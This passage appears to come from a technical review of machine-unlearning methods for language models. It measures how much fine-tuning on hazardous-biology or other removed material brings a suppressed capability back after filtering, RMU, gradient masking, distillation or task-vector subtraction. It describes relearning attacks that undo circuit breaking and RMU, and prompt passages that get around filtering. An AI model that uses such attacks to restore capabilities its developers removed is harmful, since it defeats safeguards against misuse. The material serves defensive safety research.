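Developers can also keep a capability out of a model or remove it before or during training, or by rebuilding the finished network. Researchers have measured how much retraining brings the capability back in each case. None of these experiments tested task vector subtraction, but they show how much retraining an edited model would have to withstand before the capability could be called erased.

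### Filtering the training data

If a developer removes every text about a subject before training, the model is a retrained reference, and its relearning ratio is 1 by definition. Filtering experiments are useful because they measure how much training a model needs when it starts without the knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A weaker version used a small classifier to readmit some of the flagged documents late in training. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

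They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about hazardous biology, which took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two graphics cards. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's activations on hazardous text. This implies a relearning ratio below about 0.1 for circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' answers about hazardous biology.

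Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. The filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but every combination of defences failed when the models were fine-tuned and then asked questions with such passages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered training data by token (a word or word fragment) as well as by document. A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article about water-saving farms even if only one sentence is about food poisoning. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With one version of the token filter, the model saw medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them, while the other version replaced them with a placeholder.

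Rathi and Radford also made unfiltered models forget medicine with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts internal activations. They fine-tuned all the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unedited model. The 1.8-billion-parameter RMU model needed fewer tokens than any of the filtered ones, but the relearning ratio depends heavily on which filtered model serves as the reference:

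| Reference model | Relearning ratio for RMU |
|---|---|
| Trained without medical documents | 0.67 |
| Not trained to predict medical tokens | 0.33 |
| Medical tokens replaced | 0.08 |

An imperfect document filter makes an edit look closer to erasure than it is. RMU appears to have erased much of the capability when compared with a model trained on filtered documents, but that model had still seen medical sentences in other documents, which made the capability easier for it to learn too. RMU also lost robustness faster than filtering did as the models grew, so a ratio measured on a small model may overstate how well RMU works on larger ones.

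Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology, which borders on medicine, but not on other subjects. A linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. This is direct evidence that a successful probe doesn't show that a model has learned a subject. The probe did worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one when it had to distinguish neurology from infectious disease.

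### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Ordinary training spreads a capability over weights that other tasks also use. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead controls which weights each training example can change. The method adds units to some layers, directs the updates from selected text mainly to those units, and deletes the units after training. A little more training on other text then repairs the damage from the deletion.

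Their main test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The stories to be forgotten made up a fifth of the data and mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. The model originally trained without any of these stories was the most resistant to relearning them when retrained on 64 of them. Gradient routing was no better than RMU once Cloud and colleagues corrected for its damage to performance on other stories, but the two methods together did better than either alone.

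A filter leaves unlabelled forest stories in the training data, and the model learns from them as usual. With routing, the extra units already help predict forest stories, so unlabelled ones also tend to strengthen those units. This effect, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption, made routing more robust than filtering when many forest stories lacked a label, but the routed model performed worse on the retained stories.

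A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen units initially hurt performance on general text even more than on hazardous biology. Cloud and colleagues then trained the model on general text for 32 steps and on two hazardous-biology documents for 20 steps. The loss ended 0.18 above its original value on hazardous biology and 0.03 above on general text. This shows some selective removal, but training on two documents is a very small attack.

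Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the method further at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme. Selective gradient masking reserves one attention head and a few other units in every layer for the unwanted subject. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text confidently labelled as something else passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to work without them.
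- The remaining text changes all the weights.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. This is a form of subtraction, but unlike an ordinary task vector, the subtracted vector contains everything the labelled text taught the model.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then fine-tuned it on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything. They compared this model with RMU and with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

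| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

The relearning ratio is about 0.15 for RMU with either filter as the reference, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for gradient masking. The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. To recover the capability, the model edited with gradient masking needed further training on about two thirds of that amount, while the RMU model needed about a tenth.

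Gradient masking left the model slightly worse on general text, equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training compute. General damage can slow relearning, so Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same general loss as the gradient-masked model. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the gradient-masked model followed the same curve as the weakly filtered one. General weakness might therefore explain its small lead over the weak filter, but not all of its resistance to relearning.

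A separate test on English and Spanish stories measured how much a model learns outside the reserved weights when it trains on unlabelled text. A 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after its reserved weights were deleted, it was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on about one million. This leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest one tested was tiny by current standards.

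Both methods require the developer to plan the removal before pre-training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to already pre-trained models with a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks called experts. The method trains a set of removable experts on hazardous text, and trains the original experts on general text with the removable ones switched off. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts is supposed to decay because it isn't used. But the attention layers and other shared weights stay frozen, so any features they already contribute to that knowledge survive the removal and could speed up relearning.

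### Training a new network on the edited one's outputs

Many unlearning methods try to make an edited model behave like a reference model retrained without the unwanted data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether matching the reference's behavior is enough to remove a capability. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a reference on English alone. They also trained a pair of 300-million-parameter models on arithmetic, one with multiplication and division and a reference without them.

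They then trained the full model to reproduce the reference's output probabilities, on both the retained and the unwanted material, until almost no difference remained. They gave a randomly initialised network the same training, so all three models behaved nearly alike. They then trained each model on the unwanted material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the attacker's best result. The full model, which had once known Korean or multiplication, recovered it much faster than the reference, while the randomly initialised network relearned it at about the same speed as the reference.

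This is the clearest evidence that matching a retrained model's outputs doesn't prove a capability has been erased. The two imitators had the same teacher and training, so the difference in relearning must come from what their starting weights contained.

Distillation trains one network to imitate another's outputs. A developer normally has no retrained reference model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues also used models edited by RMU and two other unlearning methods as teachers. Recovering the capability was much harder in randomly initialised students than in their teachers, and in some cases nearly as hard as in the reference. The students copied the teachers' suppressed behaviour but not the weights that had made recovery easy. The result depended on the quality of the edit. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher had already lost much of its ability to add and subtract, and its student was less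 resistant to recovery than the other students.

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as training from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper method, UNDO, which damages the edited model and then repairs it by distillation from the undamaged copy:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α)·θ(edited) + αβN

Here N is random noise like that used to initialise a network. With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = β = 1 the network starts again from random weights. UNDO is similar to Weight Distortion, the noise-based method for image classifiers. In the small models, a larger α made the capability harder to recover but required more repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the retrained reference using 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining takes. The value of β mattered less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

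Results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, a general-purpose language model with two billion parameters. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. This shortens the weight vector by 25%, whereas the CLIP task vectors that Zeng and colleagues measured were less than 1% as long as the weights. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by about 5 points. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. With α at 0.6, which had worked in the small models, MMLU accuracy stayed at chance, 25%. The repair used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pre-training, so a developer with more compute might do better.

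### Hardening an edit against small weight changes

The methods so far change how the network comes about. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* keeps an ordinary unlearning method but tries to find weights from which relearning is difficult. Let F be a forget loss that is low when the model has forgotten. Sharpness-aware unlearning replaces F(θ) with its worst value nearby:

max F(θ + δ) over all changes δ of length at most ρ

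To a first approximation, this equals F(θ) + ρ‖∇F(θ)‖, so training also favours weights where the forget loss has a small gradient. Each step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that most undoes the forgetting, calculates the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

The experiments used the language model Zephyr-7B and combined sharpness-aware training with NPO, which makes unwanted answers less likely. The attack then fine-tuned the edited models for one epoch on 20, 40 or 60 examples from the forget set. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology, where lower is better, and on MMLU before the attack.

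| | No attack, % | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 44 |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 42 |
| NPO with random noise | 26 | 35 | 50 | 59 | 41 |
| NPO with weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 46 |

Sharpness-aware training delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. The plain NPO model reaches 55% with about 33 examples, by linear interpolation, so the hardened model needs just under twice as many. The 2-point drop on MMLU is also only part of the total damage, because NPO had already done some. Models edited with RMU scored 57%.

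The small protected region helps explain the modest gain. The experiments used ρ = 0.01. A change of that size, spread evenly over seven billion weights, moves each weight by about one ten-millionth. Fine-tuning almost certainly moves the weights further than that. Enlarging the region isn't an easy solution, because forgetting was less effective at ρ = 0.1.

Some of the recovery may come from patterns in the questions, as in Feng and colleagues' test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same benchmark. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology texts, scores often rose. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested models without showing them the options together. The Zephyr experiment didn't include a comparison model that had never learned the material, so its results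 can't separate these effects from surviving knowledge.

Newer methods have improved on these results. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which emphasises plateaus in the loss, reports 36% accuracy after relearning on 60 examples, compared with 63% for plain NPO. It uses the same model and benchmark as the sharpness experiment, and plain NPO has the same score at 60 examples in both. However, after three epochs plain NPO reached 51% in the newer experiment and 63% in the older one, so the attacks weren't identical. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also found less recovery with its own addition to unlearning when it compared checkpoints with matching scores.

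### Subtracting a vector from an earlier checkpoint

Model State Arithmetic changes the task vector instead. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, start from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, that predates the unwanted material. They fine-tune it on that material and subtract the resulting change from the final model:

θ(new) = θ(final) − α·[θ(checkpoint after fine-tuning) − θ(checkpoint)]

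They can also add a second vector, scaled separately, to protect retained data.

This should help because a task vector from a model that already knows the material contains little of that knowledge. The earlier checkpoint hasn't yet learned the material, so its weight change during fine-tuning reflects that learning. If the checkpoint is from just before the final model's fine-tuning, the main formula is the one Cai and colleagues used to remove knowledge of invented authors.

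Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, removing 20 of the 200 invented authors from OLMo-2-7B. They used another language model to classify each answer as closest in meaning to the true answer, the retrained reference's answer or a wrong one. The table shows how often OLMo-2-7B did not give the true answer about a removed author, how often it matched the reference's answer instead, and how often it still answered correctly about other authors.

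| | Avoids true answer, % | Matches reference, % | Keeps other authors, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 19 | 14 | 94 |
| Vector from the final model | 53 | 26 | 82 |
| Vector from the last checkpoint before the authors | 84 | 42 | 82 |
| Vector from a checkpoint 3.5 trillion tokens earlier | 78 | 31 | 64 |
| Retrained reference | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The earlier vector removes more without further reducing performance on the other authors, but only if the checkpoint isn't too old. The result is still far from what retraining achieves.

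A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the checkpoint. Rezaei and colleagues taught a one-billion-parameter Llama model about the authors and then trained it on about 20 million tokens of web text. When the vector came from the instruction-tuned model before it saw the authors, a statistical test detected no difference from the retrained reference (p = 0.70). The test did detect a difference when the vector came from just after the model had learned about them (p ≈ 10⁻⁹). Both checkpoints came before the web text, so the result depended on whether the model had already learned about the authors.

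Model State Arithmetic looks even better on another benchmark, RESTOR. Training on false statements about real people and places lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. Ordinary subtraction brought it to 44.5% and Model State Arithmetic to 64.0%. But if the false statements were all the model had learned since the checkpoint, subtracting their vector at full strength comes close to restoring the old weights. The results with OLMo are more informative because some vectors came from much older checkpoints. Using those vectors raised accuracy from 37.6% to between 45.7% and 47.8%, compared with 49.8% for the model that never saw the false statements.

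Rezaei and colleagues' main experiments measure answers, memorisation and membership inference, but not relearning. They show that a better-chosen vector brings a model's behaviour closer to that of a retrained model. Given Lee and colleagues' result, relearning could still be fast even if the two models' behaviour matched perfectly. Model State Arithmetic has one advantage over training a model to imitate outputs, since it tries to reverse the original weight change, but it is not yet known whether that slows relearning.

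### Comparing the costs

The next table puts the relearning results together. Model sizes are in parameters.

| Method and source | Model | Retraining | Resistance | Cost to other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | Over 10 times that of circuit breaking | None observed |
| Token filtering, Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Until medical loss matches an unfiltered model | 13 times as many tokens as RMU | Slightly lower biology scores |
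| Gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues | 28 million | 64 stories | Similar to RMU, below filtering | Higher loss on retained stories |
| Selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Until biology loss matches an unfiltered model | 7 times as many tokens as RMU, similar to filtering | 5–6% of training compute |
| UNDO, Lee and colleagues | 100 and 300 million | 500 steps, 8 and 2 million tokens | Close to retraining at its strongest | Usually within 5% of the edited model |
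| UNDO, Lee and colleagues | 2 billion | Several attacks | Better than the edit alone | About 5 points on MMLU |
| Sharpness-aware NPO, *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* | 7 billion | 20 to 60 examples | Slightly under twice as many examples as NPO | 2 points on MMLU beyond NPO's own cost |

Comparisons within a row are sound because each experiment retrained its models in the same way, but retraining differed too much between rows for most comparisons across them. It used at most 60 examples for the sharpness-aware model and 305 million tokens for the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model. When Lee and colleagues ran their 500-step attack on small models that had undergone sharpness-aware training, those models lost much of their resistance, while models treated with UNDO resisted better.

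The two experiments that use RMU as a baseline and retrain to a fixed loss are the most alike. But their factors of 7 and 13 come from different subjects, model sizes and filters, so they don't show that token filtering is nearly twice as good as gradient masking.

How much an attacker recovers can depend heavily on the attack method. *Distance Is Not Enough* reports that plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any of its models, including the one trained without the forget set, so that attack couldn't distinguish erasure from suppression. Training on forget and retain data together recovered the most. For some models, retain data alone recovered little, but adding forget data recovered most of the forgotten content. With enough training, the attacker could recover content after every removal method, so the speed of recovery is the useful measure.

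An experimenter could place subtraction on this scale without more pre-training, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, a reference that is normally too expensive to produce. The experimenter would fine-tune the unfiltered model on hazardous biology, subtract the resulting task vector from the original unfiltered model, and retrain both the result and the filtered model. The controls for general damage would be the same as in the proposed test with trees.
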